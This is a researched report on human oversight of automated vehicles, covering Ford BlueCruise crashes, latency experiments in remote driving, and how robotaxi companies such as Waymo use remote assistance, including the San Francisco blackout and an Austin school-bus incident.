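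The car had not recognised the Honda as a hazard either. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to prevent sudden braking when the sensors misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars. The owner's manual warned that the system was not for avoiding collisions, but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not respond.

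In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at about 116 km/h at 3:16 a.m. through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. A car had broken down in the left lane, and a second driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford warned its driver to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the camera classified her as looking at the windscreen, but a still image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators repeated the pose in an identical model, and the camera consistently classified a person looking at the phone as looking at the road. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit.

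The Ford's sensors tracked a moving car about 71 metres ahead until 1.8 seconds before impact. This was probably a Hyundai that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The system then registered nothing in its lane until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it detected a stationary car 15 metres away. Its confidence in that detection was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. In the last fifth of a second it requested a collision warning, which may never have sounded. The crash killed both drivers who had stopped.

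The evidence on whether an attentive driver would have avoided these crashes is mixed. In San Antonio, a woman driving ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time, without jerking the wheel. In Philadelphia, the Hyundai's driver also avoided hitting the stopped cars, but lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford driver there could see the stopped cars for at most about five seconds, and perhaps less because the Hyundai may have blocked her view. She would have had nearly eight seconds if she had been driving at the speed limit.

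The NTSB blamed the San Antonio crash on distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by the phone. It also faulted Ford for letting the system hold such a speed through roadworks. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk. According to the broadcaster KTVZ, Ford also told CNN that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both points are compatible with the board's criticism, which concerns what Ford designed the system to allow.

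Stricter monitoring is already possible. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP gives its best marks only to cars that warn drivers who look away for more than three seconds at a time, or whose repeated glances away add up to ten seconds in any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the impact, so a car built to those rules might well have warned him again. The rules also require cars to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel.

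In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that the US regulator require similar monitoring and that Ford keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is active. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The regulator had three BlueCruise investigations open at the time. Prosecutors had charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, but Newsday reported that the court had set no trial date.

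Better emergency braking could help even when the driver does nothing. From September 2029, most new cars sold in the United States must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 100 km/h and at least begin braking at speeds up to 145 km/h, including at night. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling as fast as the one in the San Antonio crash would hit the Honda at about 63 km/h instead of 119 if it began braking 44 metres away, the distance needed to stop from 100 km/h. According to estimates the board cites, that would lower the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

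### What crash reports cannot show

Crash reports don't include drivers who look up, see a stopped car and brake in time. Ten crashes could be ten failures in a hundred dangerous situations or ten in a million, so crash reports alone can't show how often drivers fail in such situations.

California's test programme comes closest to providing a count of successful takeovers. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or almost 1,300 disengagements for each crash. This ratio is not a success rate for takeovers, because some crashes involved no disengagement and a disengagement did not necessarily prevent anything. The state keeps disengagements and accidents in separate databases, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. Critics quoted by VentureBeat also say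 that the definition of a disengagement lets companies leave events out, and the people taking over are again professionals.

Even crashes involving private cars can go unrecorded. Since 2021, US manufacturers have had to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within the previous 30 seconds, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the national total, while nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars notify the company of most of these crashes automatically, so the differences between manufacturers' totals reflect how they learn of crashes more than how often their drivers fail to take over.

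Investigators also can't always recover the crucial seconds before a crash. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the forward camera's pictures recorded nothing. The one in Philadelphia saved two seconds before the impact, too little to show when the Hyundai swerved and the stopped cars came into view. The NTSB wants all new Level 2 cars to record the system's status, warnings and faults. This would let investigators explain more crashes, but it wouldn't provide data on ordinary takeovers because the recorders only store data around a crash.

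To learn how often drivers take over successfully, manufacturers would have to log every warning and response, including the uneventful ones. Ford already collects some of this data through a programme that records speed, BlueCruise status and warnings to the driver once a second on approved motorways. It uses the results for its own evaluation.

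## Driving a car from a distance: experiments on delay and perception

A remote driver sees the road as it was a fraction of a second ago, and the car responds to her steering another fraction of a second later. A driver on board has almost no delay of either kind. Experiments on remote driving measure both delays and test how much delay a person can handle.

### Where the delay comes from

A camera on the car records a frame. A computer compresses it and sends it over a mobile network to the remote station, where another computer decompresses and displays it. The driver reacts by turning a wheel or pressing a pedal. The station sends that movement back over the network as a command, and motors in the car, called actuators, move the steering, throttle or brakes.

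Engineers call the delay from camera to screen "glass-to-glass" latency, and the delay from the remote steering wheel to the car's steering wheel "motion-to-motion" latency. Their sum is the latency of the whole loop, excluding the driver's reaction time.

The table compares typical values from a review with figures from a research car in Luxembourg. The review is *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024). *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) describes the car.

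| Step | Typical values | Luxembourg car on 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 17–33 ms | about 120 ms |
| Preparing the video | 17–50 ms | 39 ms |
| Network, car to station | 25–50 ms | 15 ms |
| Decoding | 17–32 ms | 11 ms |
| Screen | about 44 ms | 8 ms |
| Reading and processing the command | Negligible | about 25 ms |
| Network, station to car | 32 ms | 10 ms |
| Actuators | about 50 ms | about 270 ms |
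| Whole loop | about 200–290 ms | about 500 ms |

The typical values don't include fluctuations in network delay, which can add as much as about 150 milliseconds, or the roughly 40 milliseconds a 4G network takes to transfer a moving car's connection from one mast to the next.

In Luxembourg, the camera and the steering accounted for nearly 400 of the 500 milliseconds of delay, and the network for only 25. Even a network with no delay would have left the driver with about 475 milliseconds. These shares are partly estimates, because the team couldn't time the camera and the steering motor directly and assigned them the delay that the other steps didn't account for.

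A network adds more delay when it is congested or carries more data. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report tests on a public 5G network in which 25 megabytes of uncompressed images took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds to arrive, while a 40-kilobyte message took 80 to 200. Geographical distance adds less delay. A signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds, and Kamtam's team cites remote driving over 5,200 kilometres.

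### How researchers time the loop

Glass-to-glass latency is fairly easy to measure. Researchers put a small light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the screen, then time the delay between the light turning on and the sensor detecting it. Motion-to-motion latency is harder to measure because the two steering wheels are in different places, so timing their movements requires precisely synchronised clocks.

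In *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) fixed magnets to both wheels and recorded when each magnet passed a sensor. With the car standing still, the median delay was 875 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 931 over 5G. At about 10 km/h over 5G, it fell to 768 in one test and 815 in another, probably because tyres turn more easily when rolling.

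In February 2026 the team reported a median delay of only 311 milliseconds for the stationary car over 5G. The team had replaced the magnets with gyroscopes, which detect the moment a wheel starts to turn. The magnets had registered a movement only when the wheel reached a certain point, so any hesitation in the steering motor counted as delay. The new set-up also switched on a light in front of the camera when the car's wheel moved, which let the team time the whole loop. That took a median of 498 milliseconds over 5G and 516 over 4G.

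The lower figure measures more precisely when the car begins to respond. But a driver entering a bend needs the wheels to reach a particular angle, and the older figures may be a better guide to when that happens.

### From milliseconds to metres

The distance a car covers during the delay is:

distance = speed × latency

| Speed | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.7 m | 2.8 m |
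| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 2.8 m | 8.3 m | 13.9 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.6 m | 10.8 m | 18.1 m |

These distances add to the distance the car travels while the driver reacts. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car moving at 50 km/h and the driver needs one second to react, a car with the driver on board travels about 14 metres before it starts to brake. With a remote driver and a 500-millisecond loop, it travels about 21 metres.

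A remote driver can compensate for late braking by going more slowly or keeping a larger gap, but late steering is harder to manage. The driver sees the car drifting left and steers right, but the picture shows no change, so she steers further. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the car has turned too far. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads*, analysed this problem mathematically by combining latency and speed into a single scaled delay. A delay that is harmless in a car park can therefore make the steering unstable on a faster road.

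### Is 300 milliseconds the danger point?

In Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), *Teleoperation*, 28 people drove a simulator through several scenarios with different delays and rated their workload. They already drove worse at about 300 milliseconds, and they lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on. People who call 300 milliseconds the danger point for remote driving often cite this study, but the researchers measured driving performance and workload, not the delay at which remote driving becomes unsafe.

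Later tests also found problems in roughly this range. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a small mobile robot under six different delays. Their speed and accuracy first dropped clearly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated runs in which lane-keeping software became unstable once the video was 150 to 225 milliseconds late. Delaying the commands as well made it unstable sooner. The software could not anticipate or adapt, so human drivers may lose control less abruptly.

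Kamtam and colleagues conclude from their review that delays below 170 milliseconds have little effect and that drivers can adapt to delays of up to about 300. Between 300 and 500, drivers struggle even at low speed, and above 700 remote driving is almost impossible. Many such thresholds come from other fields. Provost's team cites a 170-millisecond limit from a 2007 review of remotely operated robots. Its figures of 100 milliseconds for the first effects and 500 for unacceptable performance come from a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games.

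There is less evidence from full-sized cars. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) recorded about 250 seconds of remote steering in the Luxembourg car and found delays of up to 750 milliseconds. It judged the system safe below 20 km/h, based on the steering data rather than a safety test, but this is consistent with the simulator findings. At 20 km/h a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance it covers in 300 milliseconds at 50 km/h.

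Remote drivers have also worked in city traffic, with a safety driver on board. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when the safety driver intervened in response to the remote driver's actions. The researchers classified the interventions by severity and recommend targeted training. These cases show that remote drivers make mistakes that matter on real streets, but without the distance driven, we can't calculate a rate to compare with ordinary driving.

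### Why an unsteady delay can be worse than a long one

A remote driver can learn to steer half a second early if the delay is always half a second. If the delay keeps changing, she can't tell whether the car has failed to carry out a command or hasn't received it yet.

Liu, Kwak and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network*, tested remote driving with 11 people and a one-tenth-scale model car. The researchers first measured 4G network delays of 56 to 358 milliseconds during a 22-mile drive in a real car. In the laboratory, each participant then drove the model around a winding track with no added delay, with a delay that varied as on the real network, and with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds.

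| Added delay | Lap time | Lane-crossing errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Variable, averaging 95 ms | 2 times baseline | 3 times baseline |
| Constant 358 ms | 1.5 times baseline | 2 times baseline |

People drove better with the constant delay than with the variable one, although the constant delay was more than three times as long as the variable delay's average. At first they underestimated the longer delay and drove too fast, but they made fewer errors with each lap. They did not improve in the same way with the variable delay, and some resorted to moving a little, then stopping until the picture caught up.

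The result suggests a remedy in which the station holds back every frame until it is as old as the slowest one, giving the driver a smooth but older picture. At 50 km/h, increasing the delay from an average of 95 milliseconds to a constant 358 means the car travels 5 metres during the delay instead of 1.3. A system could instead use a shorter delay and skip the few frames that arrive too late.

Neumeier and colleagues found, by contrast, that variable latency did not necessarily make people drive worse. Liu's team notes that earlier studies of small variations also disagreed. How much variable latency harms driving probably depends on how much the delay varies and how the software handles late frames.

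Sending the video over two networks could also steady it. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, drove around Modena at about 30 km/h and sent every video packet over both 5G and short-range roadside radio. The roadside radio lost packets where no transmitter was nearby, and 5G filled the gaps. The team reports that the radio was faster in 96.7 per cent of comparisons, but the formula printed in the paper implies that 5G was faster, so either the formula or the conclusion is wrong. The team gives 100 to 150 milliseconds as the usual target for the whole loop, well below the delay in Luxembourg.

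### What the screen leaves out

Even with no delay, a remote driver has less information than someone in the car. She can't feel the car braking or a wheel hitting the kerb, and without an audio feed she can't hear a siren. A flat picture makes distances hard to judge. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites an earlier study in which people who relied on remote video did poorly at finding their bearings and identifying objects.

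Extra sensors can replace some of the information a remote driver lacks. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) had 18 people drive a car-sized vehicle around a 40-metre obstacle course in a car park three times, using a different display each time. One display showed images from three cameras, another showed only the surroundings as measured by lidar, a laser scanner that records distances, and the third combined the front camera with a lidar view from above. People finished fastest with the combined display and found it less demanding than either of the others.

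An earlier study with 150 people found that a view from above sometimes made important features harder to notice. Those participants only watched, whereas Kuczma's had to steer around obstacles. A view from above is well suited to placing a car between two fixed objects, but it may not help a driver notice a pedestrian about to cross. Kuczma's course had no moving traffic, and the video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, so the experiment can't show how the display would work in a busy street over a mobile network.

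Extra pictures can also distract. In her thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood videos of driving less well when a rear-view picture was added. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video through a headset instead of on a screen. Both results may be due to turning one's head being a more natural way to look around than scanning several pictures.

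### How long a newcomer needs to understand the scene

A remote driver also doesn't know what happened before she connected. For example, she won't have seen a cyclist the car overtook ten seconds earlier who is now in its blind spot.

The best estimate of how long a driver needs to take in the surrounding traffic comes from *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 participants reconstructed motorway traffic from short video clips. They stopped getting better at placing the surrounding cars after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but needed longer to judge relative speeds.

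These participants sat at a monitor, felt no motion and heard only a standard motorway sound unrelated to the traffic, so they were more like remote drivers than drivers on board, though with a perfect picture. In a small pilot for the experiment, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and nobody felt ready in less than three.

A distracted driver on board may not understand the road much sooner than a remote driver. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that she needs about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. In another experiment, cited in the 2017 paper, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as if they had been driving all along. But a driver on board can feel the car's motion and turn her head, and she often starts steering within 3 seconds, before she fully understands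 the traffic. A remote driver first has to receive the alert and connect to the car.

In 12 seconds a car travels 167 metres at 50 km/h and 333 metres at 100 km/h, so a remote driver who is not already watching cannot help in an emergency. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a procedure, based on expert interviews, that avoids this problem. The car alerts the operator while making a safe stop. The operator connects, studies the scene and takes over only when the car has reached a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator then chooses between driving and assisting, and keeps watching for a while after handing control back.

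### Alternatives to steering from afar

In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) describe remote operation as either supporting or replacing the functions of the automated driving system. Latency matters more as the remote operator replaces more of those functions.

| Method | What the person sends | What a one-second delay does | Suitable speed |
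|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Continuous steering and braking | Makes steering almost impossible | Low, unless latency is short and steady |
| Direct control with a predictive display | The same | Leaves other road users out of date on the screen | Low to moderate |
| Drawing a path | A line or a few points | Starts the manoeuvre a second late | Low, usually from a standstill |
| Choosing a proposal | One selection | Starts the manoeuvre a second late | Higher, if the car can drive on or stop safely while it waits |

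Direct control is the most flexible because it needs only working steering and brakes from the automated driving system. Kamtam's team recommends it for low to medium speeds. Most of the studies in the team's review stay below 50 km/h, though a few have a maximum of 100 km/h or more.

A predictive display is meant to compensate for the delay by drawing the car's estimated current position over the old picture. The software estimates this position from the car's speed and the commands already sent to it. The display can't show a child who stepped off the kerb after the camera took the picture. According to Kamtam and colleagues, predictive methods also work less well as the delay grows or becomes unsteady.

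Another approach is to let the car make the fast corrections. *Vehicle Teleoperation* compares a delay predictor with this approach, in which the station sends a series of target positions and headings for the car to follow. The person still steers, but the car's controller works out the wheel movements, so late commands should cause less overshooting.

The operator can go further and draw a path by marking a few points, for example around roadworks, and the automated driving system checks the path and follows it. Under the definitions of Shi and colleagues, this is assistance, and the system may replan or reject the path. Latency then no longer affects the steering, but it matters again if the path leads outside the system's operating conditions, because the operator must watch for collisions there and her order to stop will also arrive late. During a 500-millisecond loop delay, a car travels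 a tolerable 1.4 metres at 10 km/h, but almost 7 metres at 50 km/h.

Remote operation takes the least effort and data when the operator chooses among the car's own proposals, such as waiting behind a parked van or passing it on the left. This method fails if none of the proposals is right, for instance because the system hasn't recognised that a police officer is waving the car onto the pavement. It can work at high speed if the operator is asked early enough. If a car travelling at 100 km/h is alerted to roadworks two kilometres ahead, the operator has 72 seconds to connect, understand the scene and choose, which is enough, and the car can still stop if nobody responds.

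All these methods work better if the operator is looking at the right car. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested an aid that shows how long a car has been stationary and alerts the operator after 10 seconds. It reduced unnecessary interventions, presumably because many stopped cars are only waiting at a junction and soon move off without help.

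In Peng and colleagues' more ambitious FleetAgent, each car sends a short message listing the lane markings, the objects it has detected and its planned path. A language model on a server then rates from 0 to 10 how urgently the car needs attention and writes an explanation for the operator. This took 4.4 seconds on average, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 61 metres, so the software can help to sort requests but can't prevent an imminent crash. In a test on recorded drives, about 12 per cent of its ratings were either too low or more than two points too high. No operators took part, so it is unknown whether the explanations help anyone understand a scene faster. The messages also contain only what the car has detected, so if its sensors miss a pedestrian, the model has no information about her, whereas a person watching the video might notice her.

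## Remote assistance in commercial service

At most companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States, remote staff answer requests from the vehicle while the automated driving system keeps driving. They don't steer it remotely. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent questions about this work to seven companies. Their replies and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, describe the work in unusual detail. But the companies were describing their own operations, and investigators and regulators have since documented cases in which remote assistance went wrong.

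### What remote staff may do

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gives its remote staff no control over the vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that staff can, for example, advise a lorry about an unusual road closure, but that the lorry follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility told him that its staff may suggest or approve driving choices beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but have no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator.

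The table combines the companies' letters with the latencies that Markey's office collected.

| Company | What remote staff do | Control over movement | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | None | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | None | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
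| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, reposition the car | Direct driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | A 2 mph (3 km/h) nudge, unused outside training | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla described direct driving as a last resort. Staff can take control only if the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph (16 km/h). This lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The cap looks sensible because it is below the 20 km/h that the Luxembourg researchers considered safe for remote driving. But Tesla gave Markey no latency figures, although it is the only one of the seven companies whose staff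 may steer the car remotely.

Waymo's nudge tool is for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move slowly forward a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Under Shi and colleagues' test, the nudge counts as remote driving if the command goes straight to the car's controllers, and as assistance if the planning software handles it first.

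### The security case for having no remote control

If a vehicle accepts steering commands over a network, an intruder might send them too, although encryption and passwords make this harder. Aurora gives this risk as a reason to leave the function out. Its lorries can't accept remote steering, braking or acceleration commands from anyone, so an attacker who broke into the remote-assistance system couldn't use it to steer them.

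Tesla staff must identify themselves with a hardware device as well as a login, and the car checks the connection quality and its own condition before it accepts a command. Tesla also relies on the low speed cap to limit damage, since an intruder who got past the other protections would presumably be held to the same cap.

A company that leaves out remote control still faces the risk of false advice. Someone who took over an adviser's account could tell a car that a red light was green, and the car might act on it. Waymo restricts each account to the kinds of request its holder has qualified to answer, which limits what someone could do with a stolen account. A company without remote control also has to send someone to any vehicle that advice can't free. Aurora's choice seems clearly right for a lorry at motorway speed, where a malicious steering command could kill people. The case is weaker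 for a small car that accepts commands only at walking pace.

### One Waymo request from start to finish

A Waymo car sends a request when its software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round. It may send one even when it could safely continue. Software passes the request to an available agent qualified for that type of question. Some agents only check whether a car is clean or whether anyone is still inside, while others may suggest a path.

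The automated driving system keeps control while it waits for the remote agent, and it usually resolves the question before the agent replies. If it doesn't, the agent takes a few seconds to review the scene and send a suggestion. The system then compares the suggestion with what its sensors currently detect.

In one case that Waymo described to Markey, an agent suggested a path, but a cyclist was about to cross it. The car waited until the road was clear, then backed up to make room. The agent proposed that the car rejoin the road, and it did. The agent then returned to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet.

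After a collision, the car alerts remote staff within about 100 milliseconds and is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. A US-based team of senior agents then deals with the police, the passengers and the tow truck. After a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a remote agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries. She had run out between two queued vehicles, and a remote worker would have had no time to prevent the collision.

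### How much the delay matters

Markey's office criticises how widely latencies vary and cites the simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that latency becomes dangerous at 300 milliseconds. That study concerned steering, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

The agent's thinking time adds much more to the wait than the link does. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds that Waymo's overseas link takes, and almost 70 metres in an assumed five seconds for the whole request. A car that needs an answer before it reaches a hazard must therefore ask early or slow down, wherever the agent sits. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, suggests that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute to grasp a chaotic scene. This is a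 judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that every request is as quick as the average one.

Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance slows the connection. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The company argues that network routes matter more than distance, since its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that the overseas link is two-thirds slower than the US ones. Both are partly right, since the roughly 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines add at least 55 milliseconds in optical fibre, about half of the difference.

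The office also objects that the Philippine agents hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. Neither side gives error rates by location, which would be the best evidence on whether the licence matters.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. By November the company's recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, so the ratio may have changed.

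These agents wait for requests rather than each watching 43 cars, so they avoid the uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. Fatigue is still a concern on long shifts. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it would be uninformative, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. May Mobility said that companies count such sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles, but the total number of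 requests could have risen or fallen.

Staffing levels don't show the frequency of requests either. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week in February, or roughly 550 kilometres per hour for each of the 70 agents on duty. If each request took 30 seconds and agents worked without a pause, they could answer one for every 4 or 5 kilometres of driving. But the same 70 agents might answer one every 500 kilometres and spend most of the shift waiting, as a reserve for busy periods.

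Cruise, a Waymo rival that has since closed, was more open: in November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex city driving. The company put the frequency at about one session every four to five miles (6 to 8 kilometres). Vogt added that the cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and that many requests resolved themselves. If each Waymo agent handles one car at a time, agents could have attended to at most 2.3 per cent of the fleet at once in February. The percentage could have been higher among cars on the road, since some of the 3,000 were always parked or charging.

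The disclosure caused something of a scandal, which Koopman considers undeserved. He expects robotaxis to need people for years and worries more about a company pressing its engineers to reduce requests, because a car that requests help less often may take more risks. His concern is a good reason not to rank companies by their number of requests, but it does less to justify withholding how often a response changes what the car does. Markey also asked for that figure, which would be harder to dismiss as precaution.

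Good evidence on current Chinese practice is scarce. In its letter, Waymo contrasted itself with Chinese and other US companies that it said use remote driving, but it competes with those companies. A reader's comment under Koopman's essay repeats a claim from a webinar that Chinese robotaxi companies now assign more than ten vehicles to each remote supervisor. Even if this secondhand claim is right, the ratio is comparable with Waymo's 43 only if the supervisors do the same job, and watching ten cars continuously is a much harder job.

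### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm it is safe to go and wait for the answer. A few such requests cause no trouble, but that evening hundreds of cars were driving among dark signals at the same time.

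Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. It detected the first dark signals at about noon, and its cars coped for several hours without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

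Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes each, or at least 53 hours in total. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at most about 60, Waymo staff or others had to retrieve the car manually. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved.

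Waymo cautions against treating all 1,593 stops as failures at dark signals. The commission counts any stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it isn't always possible to tell from the logs whether the help was necessary. Some of the cars were probably stuck in the same jams as other traffic, or behind another stationary vehicle. The caveat is reasonable, so the number of stops caused by slow replies is unknown. But Waymo acknowledges that requests came in faster than its agents could handle them and that some cars blocked junctions as a result.

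The company has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they request help less often. If the alert had existed in December, Waymo might have acted well before 5:55 p.m. But both changes apply only to dark signals, and an earthquake or a flood would lead cars to request help with other problems. Koopman argues that companies need a way to bring in extra staff quickly for such events, and that they need more of them if their cars request help readily. Zoox told Markey that when its staff are overloaded, it can call in more people, move requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking cars off the road is probably the most dependable of these options in a citywide emergency, provided the company does it before the cars start to block junctions.

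The blackout also bears on the companies' assurance that their vehicles are safe without remote help. A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely without help, but it may well need help to start moving again. Markey's office confuses these two kinds of dependence when it argues that a vehicle designed to stop when it loses contact must depend on its remote staff. One stopped car delays its passengers, but dozens stopped at junctions during an emergency may also delay fire engines.

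### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car stopped, then sent a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

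A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" to a query from a Waymo stopped near a school bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

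Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations are less likely because the agent worked in Michigan. The agent therefore presumably had a US licence, and Waymo's domestic connections are faster than its overseas ones. It seems at least as plausible that the agent misread the picture or answered hastily, though the board has not said what the agent saw.

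The incident casts doubt on Waymo's claim that its cars can reject bad advice. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about traffic signals, since it asked because its own software was uncertain. In Austin, the car had done the right thing by itself before the human overruled it. A safer design might keep the car waiting until two agents agreed or its cameras confirmed that the stop arms had folded. Either check would cause some delay, but that matters much less than the safety of a bus full of children.

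Waymo cars had also passed school buses because of a software fault. The company's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off before its signals had ended. Waymo had updated the software by the time of the January incident. In November 2026 the US regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review had happened after the update. The Austin case shows that a remote assistant's answer can cause the same violation, so investigators will need the assistance logs to tell whether an incident was caused by the software or by a remote answer.

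### California's freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

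Waymo then paused all freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 US operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

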